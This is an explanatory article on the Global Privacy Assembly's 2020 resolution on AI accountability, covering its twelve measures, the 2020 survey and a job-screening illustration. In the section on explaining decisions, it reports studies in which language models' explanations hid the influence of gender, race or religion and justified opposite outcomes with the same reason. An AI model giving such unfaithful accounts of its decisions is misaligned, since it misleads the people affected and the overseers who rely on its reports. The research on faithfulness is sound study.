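# The Global Privacy Assembly's 2020 Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence

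## What is the resolution, and how did it follow from the Brussels Declaration?

The Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence is a short, non-binding policy text that privacy regulators adopted on 15 October 2020 through their worldwide forum, the Global Privacy Assembly (the Assembly). In it, they urge organisations that develop or use AI systems to consider twelve measures. These include assessing a system's possible effects on human rights before it is used, and providing human intervention, on request, in an automated decision (one that a system makes about a person with little or no human involvement). The regulators also call on one another to promote such measures, and on governments to consider changing the law. The resolution grew out of a declaration on AI ethics that the same body adopted in Brussels in 2018, and most of its details come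 from a survey of members in spring 2020.

### The Assembly and the force of its resolutions

A data protection authority, or privacy authority, is a public regulator that supervises how companies and public bodies handle personal data. Examples include the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office, France's Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés (CNIL) and Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD). These authorities meet each year at the Global Privacy Assembly. The Assembly first met in 1979, was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC) until 2019, and had more than 130 members and observers by late 2020, according to its newsletter *GPA 2020 Special Edition* (2020). It is still growing, and its *Accreditation Resolution* (2025) lists authorities from Singapore, Jamaica and Ecuador among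 the new members.

Under the Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2020), a member authority must be a public entity with a basis in law, supervise privacy or data protection law as one of its main tasks, and have suitable powers and independence. Members vote on resolutions in the closed session, the part of the annual meeting open only to members and observers. They have done so routinely since 2003, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Document Archive*.

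Under the same rules, these votes create no obligations. The Assembly has no legal status, and its members saw "no compelling need in the short-term" to give it one. The members are regulators, so a vote in the closed session commits neither their governments nor the companies they supervise. The rules describe a resolution as an offer of guidance or a contribution to public debate. After adoption, the sponsor must provide a contact point for a year, and the other members are encouraged but not required to report what they do about the resolution. An elected Executive Committee is responsible for ensuring that resolutions are applied, but its listed functions include no power to give orders or impose penalties.

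The resolution works only by influence. Eduardo Bertoni, then director of Argentina's authority, wrote in the Global Privacy Assembly's newsletter that past resolutions were "very useful as international standards to follow" in his country and region. Alexander White, the privacy commissioner of Bermuda, also said in the newsletter that a newly founded office gains credibility when it can show that its requirements match what regulators elsewhere regard as good practice.

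### The adoption

The 42nd closed session was due to take place in Mexico City, but because of the pandemic the members met online from 13 to 15 October 2020. The Global Privacy Assembly (2020) counted more than 100 members and observers taking part. Hong Kong's commissioner, Ada Chung, presented the AI resolution on the last day, in a 55-minute slot shared with resolutions on facial recognition, humanitarian aid and the pandemic, according to the official report on proceedings (Global Privacy Assembly, 2021). The members adopted all four by consensus.

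Neither the report nor the published text contains a dissent or an abstention. This is weaker evidence of unanimity than a roll call would be. The closed session seeks consensus first and counts votes, one per country, only when consensus fails, and the minutes carry a dissenting vote only if a member asks for it. (The members have since modernised the procedure: the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the GPA Rules and Procedures* (2024) provides for electronic voting on resolutions.)

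The version of the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on the PCPD's website lists the authorities of Hong Kong, Colombia, Germany and the United Kingdom as main sponsors. It also lists thirteen co-sponsors, from Argentina, Australia, Canada, Quebec, the European Union, Italy, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Poland, Portugal, San Marino and Burkina Faso. The rules require at least four co-sponsors, from different regions and legal traditions as far as possible. The list easily meets that standard, although Burkina Faso is the only African country represented.

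The list of co-sponsors varies between copies. The Spanish version, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolución adoptada sobre la rendición de cuentas responsable [y demostrable]* (2020), has the same thirteen. The Polish regulator's copy has twelve, without Australia. The French text, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Résolution sur la responsabilisation dans le développement et l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2020), also has twelve, but it includes Ontario and omits Australia and Burkina Faso. Eleven co-sponsors appear in every copy. None of the copies has a note explaining the differences, which don't affect the resolution's substance.

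### The text and its definition of accountability

The resolution opens with ten recitals, clauses that give the members' reasons. Five operative paragraphs follow, and then an explanatory note with the survey results.

The first operative paragraph lists the twelve measures, which the members urge organisations only "to consider implementing". In the next paragraph, they drop the word "consider" and urge organisations to implement accountability measures that suit the risk to human rights. In the remaining paragraphs, the members call on themselves to work with organisations in their jurisdictions. They also encourage governments to consider amending data protection law, and encourage standards bodies and others to work with the authorities to develop accountability mechanisms, such as certification.

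Summaries of the resolution tend to omit its cautious wording. The policy group CAIDP reported in *Privacy Commissioners Adopt Resolutions on AI, Facial Recognition* that the Assembly had urged organisations "to implement accountability measures, including a human rights impact assessment". That is right for accountability measures in general, but the Assembly only asked organisations to consider a human rights impact assessment. A company that considered all twelve measures and rejected half of them for stated reasons would have met the request in the first paragraph.

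In a recital, the members define accountability as "the compliance and demonstration of compliance with personal data protection and privacy regulations". They add that it is achieved through measures that are appropriate, practicable, systematic and effective. An accountable organization therefore obeys the rules and can prove it. For example, a bank that deletes rejected loan applications on time complies with a retention rule. It is accountable in this sense if it can also produce the policy, the deletion log and the name of whoever checks the log.

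This definition depends on existing data protection law. Where that law requires little, organisations have little to demonstrate compliance with, and an AI system that handles no personal data may not be covered at all. The surrounding recitals are broader. In them, the members affirm that responsibility for the operation and effects of AI systems "remains with human actors", that obligations should cover both developers and users (the organisations that use a system, not the people it affects), and that organisations are accountable to the people affected as well as to regulators. The members do not reconcile the narrow definition with these broader statements, and the first of the twelve measures, which concerns human rights as a whole, also goes beyond compliance with privacy rules.

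The definition was also not an Assembly-wide one. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Compendium of GPA Working Group Report Executive Summaries and Forward Looking Plans* (2020), a paper for the same closed session, shows that another working group was still planning common definitions of key terms, with accountability as its example. The translators also had trouble with the term. The Spanish text renders "accountability" as "rendición de cuentas responsable [y demostrable]", roughly "responsible [and demonstrable] rendering of accounts", with the square brackets left in.

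### The Brussels Declaration

The resolution's first recital refers to the ICDPPC's *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) (the Brussels Declaration), which the body adopted in closed session on 23 October 2018. The French and Italian data protection authorities wrote it with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and fourteen other authorities co-sponsored it. According to an ICDPPC release (2018), 236 delegates from 76 countries attended the session.

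The Brussels Declaration is broader and more general than the resolution. It consists mainly of six principles, most of which have some counterpart in the 2020 text.

| Principle (2018) | Main content | Counterpart in the 2020 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fairness and human rights | Use of data in line with its original purpose; effects on groups and society; boundaries on certain uses | Human rights impact assessment, discussion of socio-economic effects; nothing on purpose or boundaries |
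| 2. Vigilance and accountability | Audit, monitoring, impact assessment; joint responsibility of everyone in the chain | The core of the text |
| 3. Transparency and intelligibility | Research on explainable AI; notice to people who deal with an AI system; auditability | Disclosure, explanation, auditability |
| 4. Responsible design | Privacy by design and by default; documented assessment of impacts from the start | Early assessment and record-keeping; no mention of privacy by default |
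| 5. Individual rights | Access, objection, erasure; a right to avoid or challenge solely automated decisions | Explanation and human intervention on request |
| 6. Bias and discrimination | Research, accurate data, specific guidance | Testing for bias before use |

The resolution follows directly from principle 2(a) of the Brussels Declaration, in which the commissioners promoted accountability to individuals, regulators and third parties through "the realization of audit, continuous monitoring and impact assessment of artificial intelligence systems". The resolution's twelve measures include audit, monitoring and impact assessment, and its first recital repeats the list of those to whom organisations must answer.

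The larger omission concerns principle 1. In 2018 the commissioners wanted AI systems to stay consistent with their original purposes, and recognised "the need for delineation and boundaries on certain uses". The resolution has no measure on either point. The Global Privacy Assembly's newsletter presents the resolution as a response to threats including excessive data collection and unnecessary retention, yet none of the twelve measures limits what data an organisation may collect or how long it may keep it. The resolution supports such limits only indirectly, because accountability by definition includes obeying data protection law, which usually contains them, and because the members promise in the third operative paragraph to keep promoting the 2018 principles. The twelve measures concern how an organisation answers for an AI system once it has decided to have one, and leave the decision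 itself mostly to the impact assessment.

### From the Declaration to a planned statement

The summary of decisions from the ICDPPC (2018) lists two follow-ups to the Brussels Declaration: a public consultation and a permanent Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence (the AI working group). A permanent group was unusual because, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group Reports* page, working groups typically operate for a single year.

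The consultation closed on 15 February 2019 with 17 submissions, which the PCPD analysed in an annex to the report of the ICDPPC's *Working Group on Ethics and Data protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Eight of the submissions came from business: Google, the insurers Aviva and AIG, and five trade bodies. Eight Latin American civil society groups sent one joint submission. Nobody from the Asia-Pacific region replied, and the PCPD advised readers to keep in mind that business respondents predominated.

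All the respondents broadly supported the six principles. DIGITALEUROPE's *Response to ICDPPC public consultation on Ethics and Data Protection* (2019), from a European technology trade association, is typical. It welcomes the Declaration and its "right principles", then comments on the details. Their disagreements were about details. Google and Bitkom, a German digital industry association, argued that publishing source code does little for transparency, while the Latin American groups wanted more transparency and independent audits of AI in public institutions. The think tank CIPL wanted organisations to be freer to reuse data for new purposes. The European Banking Federation objected to a "right not to be subject to a decision" by a machine and proposed allowing automated decisions, with a right to request human review of significant ones.

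Several of these industry positions resemble what the members adopted in 2020. The twelve measures include no purpose limits, human intervention is available on request, and the second operative paragraph ties measures to risk, as DIGITALEUROPE and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had wanted. These similarities are weak evidence of industry influence, because risk-based rules and human review on request were already familiar in data protection, and the working group's report records no decision to adopt any respondent's proposal.

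Bitkom also argued that liability, the question of who pays when something goes wrong, belongs to civil law, and that data protection professionals should not be discussing it. The AI working group planned work on a closely related subject. It began in January 2019, co-chaired by the CNIL, the PCPD and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and drew up ten actions for 2019 to 2021. Action 5 was a statement that AI systems need the "accountability and responsibility" of the people behind them, with a draft due by June 2020 and possible adoption that autumn. Canada and Hong Kong were to draft it, perhaps with help from the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland.

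The resolution is that statement. Four of those five authorities sponsored or co-sponsored it, but Switzerland did not. The CNIL did not either, although it co-chaired the working group and had helped write the Brussels Declaration. In the recital that cites the group's programme, "accountability and responsibility" became "accountability and liability".

### The survey of May and June 2020

To turn a general statement into specific measures, the AI working group surveyed the Assembly's members in May and June 2020. It proposed 14 accountability measures, ranging from impact assessment to certification, and asked how important each was for developers and for users, whether national law or guidance already covered it, and whether organisations were ready for it. Thirty-eight members replied. The explanatory note gives the results as percentages, and the table converts the main ones into numbers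 of authorities, on the assumption that all 38 answered each question.

| Finding | Share | Authorities (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Had no law or guidelines specific to accountability in the use of AI | 68% | 26 |
| Thought organisations ready to cooperate with a regulator's investigation | 79% | 30 |
| Thought organisations ready to bear liability for failures of AI design or operation | 55% | 21 |
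| Thought organisations ready to disclose their use of AI | 53% | 20 |
| Thought organisations ready to keep records of assessment, design, development and use | 50% | 19 |
| Considered the extent of human rights impact relevant to an organisation's level of accountability | 84% | 32 |
| Named legislative change as the most important government action | 68% | 26 |
| Named engagement with organisations as most important for authorities | 63% | 24 |

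The assumption may not hold for every question. The note also gives 44% for the relevance of an organisation's technical capability, but no whole number out of 38 rounds to 44%, so perhaps a few authorities skipped that question.

Majorities rated 13 of the 14 measures important or very important, with little difference between developers and users. Only about half favoured the remaining measure, holding directors or officers personally liable when an AI system fails. The note has no percentages for the other 13. With 38 replies, a bare majority is 20, so the least popular of the 13 could have had the support of only one or two more authorities than directors' liability.

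For most of the 14 measures, only a minority of respondents thought organisations were ready. The four in the table are the exceptions. The note describes organisations as "largely" ready for these four, which is generous for record-keeping, where exactly half of respondents thought they were ready. Cooperation with an investigation scored highest, probably because many organisations already had a legal duty to cooperate. These figures reflect regulators' impressions of the organisations they supervise, as the working group did not ask the organisations themselves.

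The survey went to all members, and 38 replied. The PCPD (2020) put the number of authorities in the Assembly at over 130, which would make the response rate about 29%. The Assembly's newsletter includes observers in that figure, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher. If the 38 were a random sample of 130, the 95% margin of error around a result of 50% would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 38) × √(92/129), or about 13 percentage points. The three lower readiness scores (21, 20 and 19 authorities) are separated by one reply each, or 2.6 percentage points, so their order is not meaningful.

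The finding that most members lacked AI-specific rules is more reliable, because the same calculation puts their share between roughly 56% and 81%. But the sample was not random. Authorities with an interest in AI, or with staff to spare, were more likely to answer, and if they were also more likely to have written guidance, the share without any was higher across the whole membership than among respondents. The note contains no breakdown by region or size. General data protection law could still apply to AI in the 26 jurisdictions (68%) without AI-specific rules. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a later survey on authorities' own expertise, which also drew 38 replies, most of them European, and is easy to confuse with this one.

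The survey was small, but the resolution followed its results closely. The PCPD wrote that it and the other sponsors had proposed the resolution on the basis of those results. They had about seven weeks from the end of June, because the rules set a deadline eight weeks before the closed session. The request to governments reflects the authorities' preference for legislation, the call on members to work with organisations reflects their preference for engagement, and the paragraph on risk reflects the weight that 32 authorities gave to human rights impact. The twelve measures do not include holding organisations liable, although a majority had rated this as important and 21 authorities thought organisations were ready for it.

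## What does it ask of organisations that develop or use AI?

The twelve measures apply from the planning of an AI system through to complaints about its decisions. The Global Privacy Assembly addressed all of them to both developers and users, but did not say how a developer and a user of the same system should divide the work.

### The twelve measures

Before anyone uses a system, an organisation should assess its potential impact on human rights, including privacy and data protection (measure 1). It should test the system's robustness, reliability, accuracy and data security, and address any bias in the system or its data that may lead to unfair outcomes (measure 2). It should also keep records of the assessment, design, development, testing and use (measure 3).

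Human rights impact assessments for AI were new in 2020. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank that had taken part in the 2019 consultation, found that only a few organisations were developing them (*Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, 2020). Data protection impact assessments were more familiar, and some organisations had built wider AI assessments on them.

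Testing for bias can conflict with data protection. To compare how a system treats ethnic groups, an organisation usually needs to know who belongs to which group, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. CIPL considered it "absolutely necessary" to keep this data for testing. The AI working group had planned a separate analysis of the conflict, led by Italy, but the resolution does not address the conflict.

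Under measures 4 and 5, an organisation should disclose the results of its impact assessment, as well as its use of AI, the data being used and "the logic involved". The logic most naturally means the factors a system uses and how they affect its output. "Results" could mean a full report or a single sentence stating that the risk is acceptable. The members do not say who should receive the results, so disclosing them to a regulator or a customer would fit the wording as well as publishing them would.

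Measures 6 to 8 concern people affected by automated decisions. An organisation should identify an accountable human with whom people can raise concerns and exercise their rights, and who can trigger an evaluation of the decision process and human intervention. On request, the organisation should also explain an automated decision in clear and understandable language and have a human intervene in it. The resolution does not define "intervention" or say that the accountable human can reverse a decision. A clerk who only glanced at the system's output before confirming it would arguably satisfy measure 8. The Assembly did not adopt criteria for meaningful human oversight until 2025.

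People have to request an explanation or intervention, so they first need to know that an automated decision was made. Even those who know may not ask. One respondent from Denmark complained in the consultation that once such systems are in place, people never challenge their decisions. The respondent wanted staff to handle any challenged decision without algorithms. Measure 8 does not include this condition.

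Humans should continuously monitor a system's performance and impacts while it operates, and act "promptly and firmly" on problems (measure 9). The organisation should also have whistleblowing or reporting channels for non-compliance or significant risk (measure 10). The resolution does not specify who should receive the reports, or whether the organisation must protect staff who make them.

The last two measures open the organisation to outside scrutiny. It should make its systems auditable, so that an outsider can check how they were built and how they behave, and be ready to demonstrate accountability to data protection authorities on request (measure 11). Making a system auditable does not ensure that anyone will audit it. The organisation should also discuss the wider social and economic impact of AI with non-governmental organisations, public authorities and academics, and "ensure algorithmic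 vigilance" (measure 12), a phrase the resolution does not define.

### What the organisation decides for itself

The members ask organisations only to consider the twelve measures. The firmer request in paragraph 2 is for measures "appropriate regarding the risks of interference with human rights", and it does not refer back to the list. An organisation may therefore choose some of the twelve or use different measures. It also grades its own risk, and the resolution contains no scale of risk or examples of high-risk uses.

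Half of the survey's respondents thought an organisation's involvement in designing a system was relevant to its level of accountability, and somewhat fewer thought the same of its technical capability. Neither factor appears in paragraph 2, which mentions only the risk to human rights. A small company with no AI specialists therefore cannot use paragraph 2 to argue that less is expected of it, although the recital on accountability requires measures to be "practicable".

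Paragraph 2 also makes the impact assessment hard to avoid, because an organisation cannot choose measures that suit the risk until it has some idea of the risk. A music service might reasonably decide that its song recommendations don't need a whistleblowing channel, but it would need at least a brief assessment to justify that. CIPL proposed making such judgments by rating the sensitivity of the data and the effect of its use on people. Song recommendations would rate low on effect, while a system that rejects job applicants would rate high, even if it used no data more sensitive than a CV.

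### Changes from the survey's list

Most of the twelve measures are revised versions of the 14 that the AI working group had put to members in the survey.

| Survey, May and June 2020 | Resolution, October 2020 |
|---|---|
| Assess ethical impact before development or use | Measure 1: human rights impact |
| Test robustness and reliability | Measure 2: adds accuracy, data security and bias |
| Keep records | Measure 3: adds records of testing |
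| Disclose the ethical impact assessment | Measure 4: results of the data protection, privacy and human rights assessment |
| Disclose the use of AI | Measure 5: adds the data and the logic |
| Human monitoring of performance | Measure 9: adds impacts and prompt action |
| Human oversight of automated decisions | No separate measure; partly in 6, 8 and 9 |
| Explanation by human beings on request | Measure 7: clear language, but not necessarily from a human |
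| Human intervention on request | Measure 8 |
| Whistleblowing or reporting | Measure 10 |
| Cooperation with a regulator's investigation | Measure 11: readiness to demonstrate accountability; adds auditability |
| Liability of organisations | Absent |
| Accreditation or certification | Paragraph 5 |
| Personal liability of directors or officers | Absent |

The accountable human in measure 6 and the discussions in measure 12 have no direct counterpart in the survey.

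The change from "ethical" to "human rights" impact makes the assessment more definite, because treaties and courts have defined human rights, while organisations can choose their own ethics. The change also narrows the assessment. An employer that replaces half its staff with software may not violate anyone's rights, and effects of that kind now fall under measure 12, which only requires the organisation to discuss them.

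Liability and certification fit badly in a list addressed to organisations, because a company cannot impose liability on itself or independently certify itself. The members moved certification to paragraph 5, among the requests to governments and standards bodies, but left liability out. Paragraph 4 mentions only "the legal obligations regarding accountability".

The explanatory note also lists four of the 14 measures that few members' laws or guidance covered: directors' liability, certification, whistleblowing and disclosure of the impact assessment. The last two remain in the resolution as measures 10 and 4, so they probably go furthest beyond the rules that existed at the time.

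### An illustration: screening job applications

In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs. It buys a system that first rejects anyone who answers "no" when asked whether they have the right to work in the country. The system then scores the remaining applications and passes the 500 highest-scoring ones to recruiters, who choose the 100.

The numbers of applications and jobs come from an example in *Key findings*, part of a report on automated recruitment by the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). According to the report's summary, *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers for the report between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers volunteered, so their practices may well be better than average.

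Either the developer or the employer could carry out the impact assessment, because measure 1 calls for one before "the development and/or use" of AI. But each would lack some of the relevant information, since the developer knows the model and its training data, while the employer knows the job and the applicants. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research and regulation on AI in hiring. They point out that CV-reading software may be unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off. In the illustration, the employer chose the cut-off of 500, so a developer's assessment could not have covered its effects.

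The most sensible reading is that both the developer and the organisation using the system should assess it. The ICO takes a similar approach to bias testing in *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, where it expects employers to ask developers about their tests and also run their own trials. The ICO found that some employers had not completed a data protection impact assessment before they began, and that many of the assessments it reviewed did not meet the legal minimum.

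The results of a test done before use can also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a test of how fourteen language models (AI systems that process and write text) screened job applications. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Models from 2024 onwards either showed no racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and either showed no gender gap or favoured women. If the developer in the illustration replaced an old model with a new one, the employer's earlier test could be wrong even about which group was at a disadvantage. This is a strong reason to treat monitoring (measure 9) as a continuation of testing (measure 2). The members do not specify how often "continuously" means, but the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) suggests that employers consider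 monthly bias reviews.

Under Measure 4, the employer could publish the proportions of men and of women who passed the screening, or only a statement that it had assessed the system and found it fair. Measure 5 is more demanding, because the employer should tell applicants that a system scores them, what data it uses and roughly what counts in their favour. The ICO found that employers often gave candidates only general information about the tools, or a reference to another company's privacy policy.

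It is also unclear which of the employer's decisions are automated. No human has looked at 9,500 of the applications, but the employer might argue that none of its decisions are automated because recruiters choose the 100 trainees. The ICO found that some employers may be describing tools as support for human decisions when the tools make those decisions. It saw the greatest difficulty where employers were rejecting people. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that under UK law, employers can either involve humans meaningfully or let the system decide with safeguards.

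The question about the right to work is a harder case. The ICO holds that such a yes/no filter does not make a decision, because it applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. That is a reasonable reading of UK law, but the members adopted no definition, and the applicant is rejected either way. Someone who clicked "no" by mistake would benefit as much from an explanation and a human review as someone with a low score.

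The remaining measures depend largely on the employer's relationship with the developer. A recruitment manager could be the accountable human, but only if the developer answers the manager's questions. A recruiter who noticed that the system rejected everyone from one college would need a way to report it, ideally to the developer as well as the employer. An auditor could reconstruct a rejection only if the employer had kept the application, the score, the cut-off and the software version.

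### Can an organisation explain every decision?

CIPL, part of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, objected to broad explanation requirements before the resolution existed. It responded to the consultation in January 2019, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Submits Comments to ICDPPC Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection* (2019). The ICDPPC's *Report on 2019 Activities / 2019-2021 Forward Looking Plan* (2019) records CIPL's view that it is "practically impossible" to explain why certain complex algorithms reach a specific result, and that the organisation using a system may not have the information to explain it fully. CIPL wanted the principle to include other options, such as human review of decisions, redress and feedback tools.

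In its 2020 report, CIPL gave more detailed reasons. AI is useful partly because it finds patterns too complex for people to notice, and such patterns are hard to put into plain words. Developers also update and retrain systems, so it may be impossible to repeat an earlier decision. Humans often cannot explain their own hiring or lending decisions well either. When an explanation is inadequate, CIPL recommended visible ways to contest the decision, and warned that human review must not become a "rubber stamp".

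These are good arguments against demanding a complete account of the calculations inside a large model, but measure 7 requires much less. The employer in the illustration could tell an applicant that the system gave weight to retail experience, and that one more year of it would have lifted the score above the cut-off. CIPL lists this kind of "counterfactual" information as useful. Replacing explanation with human review would also make the review less effective, because an applicant who doesn't know the reason for a rejection can't point out that the system misread a date. CIPL also cites research that weakens its case on hiring. In citizens' juries run by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, people cared more about accuracy than transparency in healthcare, but had higher expectations of transparency in recruitment and criminal justice.

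Language models can now produce a fluent explanation of any decision on request, so the main doubt is whether the explanation matches the process that produced the decision. Researchers call this match faithfulness.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on seven models, using 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description. The researchers made two versions of each input that differed in one respect, such as a name that suggested a different gender or race, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. They checked whether the difference shifted the decisions and whether the model cited it as a factor in its written reasoning. They counted an influence as hidden if it was statistically significant and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

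Gender had a hidden influence in five of the seven models, and so did race. The shifts were about 3 to 5 percentage points, in favour of women and of applicants with Black-sounding names. At that rate, changing the name on 10,000 applications would produce a net change of 300 to 500 interview decisions. In a loan example, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the outcome, but the model justified both decisions with the same debt-to-income ratio, described as too high in the rejection and acceptable in the approval.

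The study's hiring task used only one job description, for a software engineer, and altering a CV can change more than the intended detail. The study also examined the reasoning that models wrote while deciding, which may differ from an explanation written later for an applicant. But the method worked fairly well on known cases. When the researchers told a model to follow a bias secretly, the test detected it 85% of the time.

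Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. If an explanation is faithful, they reasoned, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave a company. Five other models then predicted the answers to 7,000 related questions, first without the original explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

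(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 75% to 82.5%, for example, the score would be 0.075 / 0.25, or 30%. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained real information about its behaviour. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them.

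The two results are compatible. An explanation can be informative about the main factors in a decision and still omit a small influence of gender or race, and the omission would barely affect an average score like that of Mayne and colleagues. Explanations that are usually informative are valuable to a regulator who examines thousands of decisions, but a rejected applicant receives only one and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

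Both teams tested models from 2025, and it is unclear how far newer models will solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at naming a change to the input that would alter their answer, improving by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in some families of openly available models, but no clear trend among commercial models.

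An employer can check that kind of explanation by changing the application as the explanation describes and running the system again. To find influences that explanations omit, the employer needs paired tests like those of Arcuschin and colleagues, which belong under measures 2 and 9. Measure 7 requires explanations to be clear and understandable but does not mention accuracy. The members also dropped the survey's condition that a human should give the explanation, so an employer could pass on the model's explanation without checking it and still comply with the measure's wording.

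### Trade secrets and the public's need to check

The ICDPPC recorded a different objection to disclosure from businesses in the consultation. Google warned that publishing source code could invite malicious use and harm intellectual property, privacy and security. The insurer Aviva wanted to keep commercially sensitive information and processes confidential, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU wanted the level of detail to depend partly on trade secrets. CIPL later added that people could use such information to game a system. For instance, applicants who knew that certain words raised their score could add them.

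These concerns are strongest for source code and exact scoring rules, neither of which appears in the twelve measures, and much weaker for test results. A competitor could not copy a screening system from the proportion of men and women it selects, and an applicant could not use that figure to cheat.

The public also has good reason to want such figures. As CIPL acknowledged, people often cannot recognise unfair treatment from their own case. A rejected applicant, for example, cannot see a pattern without access to many other decisions. The Latin American groups argued in the consultation that it was unfair to make individuals responsible for understanding such complex systems.

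New York City's experience shows how secrecy can obstruct audits. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain annual bias audits and publish summaries. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that the law places no duties on the companies that sell the tools, which can cite trade secrets and decline to take part. They report that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports, and that a separate analysis of 116 audits found missing demographic data and opaque methods. Trade secrets are only one possible cause, since the law is also vague about which parts of a hiring system an audit must cover.

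Giving different audiences different information would resolve much of the conflict. CIPL suggested that an investigating regulator may need details of the model, the data and the results, while an individual needs far less. This fits the resolution well, since a developer could show confidential material to a data protection authority under measure 11, and the employer could publish test results under measure 4. Anyone who can submit applications and read the decisions can run paired tests without access to the code.

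The resolution contains no exception for trade secrets and no way to settle disputes about them. In practice, what anyone can check is likely to depend on the contract between the developer and the employer. Before buying a system, an employer that takes the twelve measures seriously would therefore need to secure the right to test it and to see the developer's own test results.

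## What does it ask of privacy authorities, and what have they done since?

In paragraph 3 of the resolution, the Assembly's members call on one another to work with organisations that develop or use AI, "in their jurisdictions and globally", and to promote the principles of the Brussels Declaration, accountability in general and the adoption of accountability measures. In paragraph 5, they encourage governments, standards bodies, companies and others to work with privacy authorities on standards and on mechanisms "such as certification", which would let an organisation show that it follows the law and acts ethically.

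Neither paragraph contains a deadline, a duty to report or a task for the AI working group. An authority could do part of what paragraph 3 requests by mentioning AI accountability in one speech, and it would not have to explain itself if it did nothing. The request about certification is even vaguer, because the Global Privacy Assembly did not specify who should write the criteria, who should issue the certificates, or whether a certificate should cover an AI system or the organisation that uses it. In the recruitment example, a certificate for the developer's scoring system would not cover the cut-off that the employer chose.

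### The facial recognition resolution

At the same closed session, the members adopted a resolution on facial recognition that did assign work. They instructed the AI working group and the working group on international enforcement cooperation to develop principles for using personal data in facial recognition.

According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2021), six authorities formed a joint sub-group in late 2020: the European Data Protection Supervisor and the regulators of the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Japan, Australia and Canada. By January 2021 they had agreed to produce a short set of principles, plans for promoting them and evaluating whether industry applied them, and a report on the results. They collected policies, enforcement cases and court judgments in February and March. In April they surveyed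 the Assembly's members on the riskiest uses of AI, and more than 35 authorities replied.

The members adopted the finished principles on facial recognition in Istanbul in 2022. There are six, according to Biometric Update's *Global data privacy regulators set resolution on facial recognition at annual meeting*. Under the principles, an organisation should, among other things, have a clear legal basis for using facial recognition and establish that the use is reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

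The comparison is slightly unfair, since the accountability resolution already contained twelve measures and no working group was needed to write more. But it had no equivalent of the rest of the sub-group's plan, because the members gave no particular body the job of promoting the measures or finding out whether organisations had adopted them.

### The AI working group in 2021

All four main sponsors belonged to the AI working group in 2021, and the PCPD co-chaired it, so they could easily have proposed follow-up work there. Yet the executive summary of the group's July 2021 report covers the facial recognition work without mentioning the accountability resolution, and the table of contents has no heading for it. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Quarterly Stocktake from the GPA's Working Groups* (2021), which covers February to April, has an entry for the group on implementing the facial recognition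 resolution but none on the accountability resolution. The simplest explanation is that the group considered the job finished, since its programme had called for a statement on accountability and the Assembly had adopted one.

The group concentrated on two other projects that year. One was the analysis of a conflict the resolution had left unresolved, between testing for bias and limiting the collection of personal data. The Italian and German authorities wrote a first draft, but the authorities leading the project saw its Eurocentric approach as its main problem. When the group called for more contributors, Canada offered to help, but no authority from the Global South did. Argentina, Colombia and Gabon all belonged to the group, so a shortage of staff is a more likely reason than a lack of members, although the report gives no reason. The group postponed presenting the finished analysis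 until 2022.

For its other project, the group surveyed authorities in the second quarter of 2021 about their own capacity and expertise in AI. The 38 respondents varied in staffing and budget. The vast majority thought it relevant to increase knowledge sharing and capacity building among authorities.

That finding matters for paragraph 3 because an authority without technical staff can promote accountability in speeches and leaflets, but will struggle to tell a company whether its bias test is sound. The working group was also short of people. A planned paper on data protection and AI innovation made no progress "due to a lack of resources", and a proposed study of AI in employment lacked volunteers, although Germany and the United Kingdom had offered to lead it.

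The group also thought that a first wave of general AI policy initiatives was ending and that more specific programmes and legislation were beginning. It expected to spend part of its next phase monitoring new laws. On that account, the resolution came near the end of the first wave.

### What the sponsors did

The best-documented follow-up took place in the weeks after the vote. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2020), a co-sponsor, publicised both the accountability and facial recognition resolutions. It used them to support the main argument of its commissioner's latest annual report to Parliament, that there is a need for legal frameworks that allow useful technology while protecting privacy. The PCPD promoted the accountability resolution in a newspaper article in November 2020, as a response to risks such as discrimination and the unauthorised re-identification of people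 from their data.

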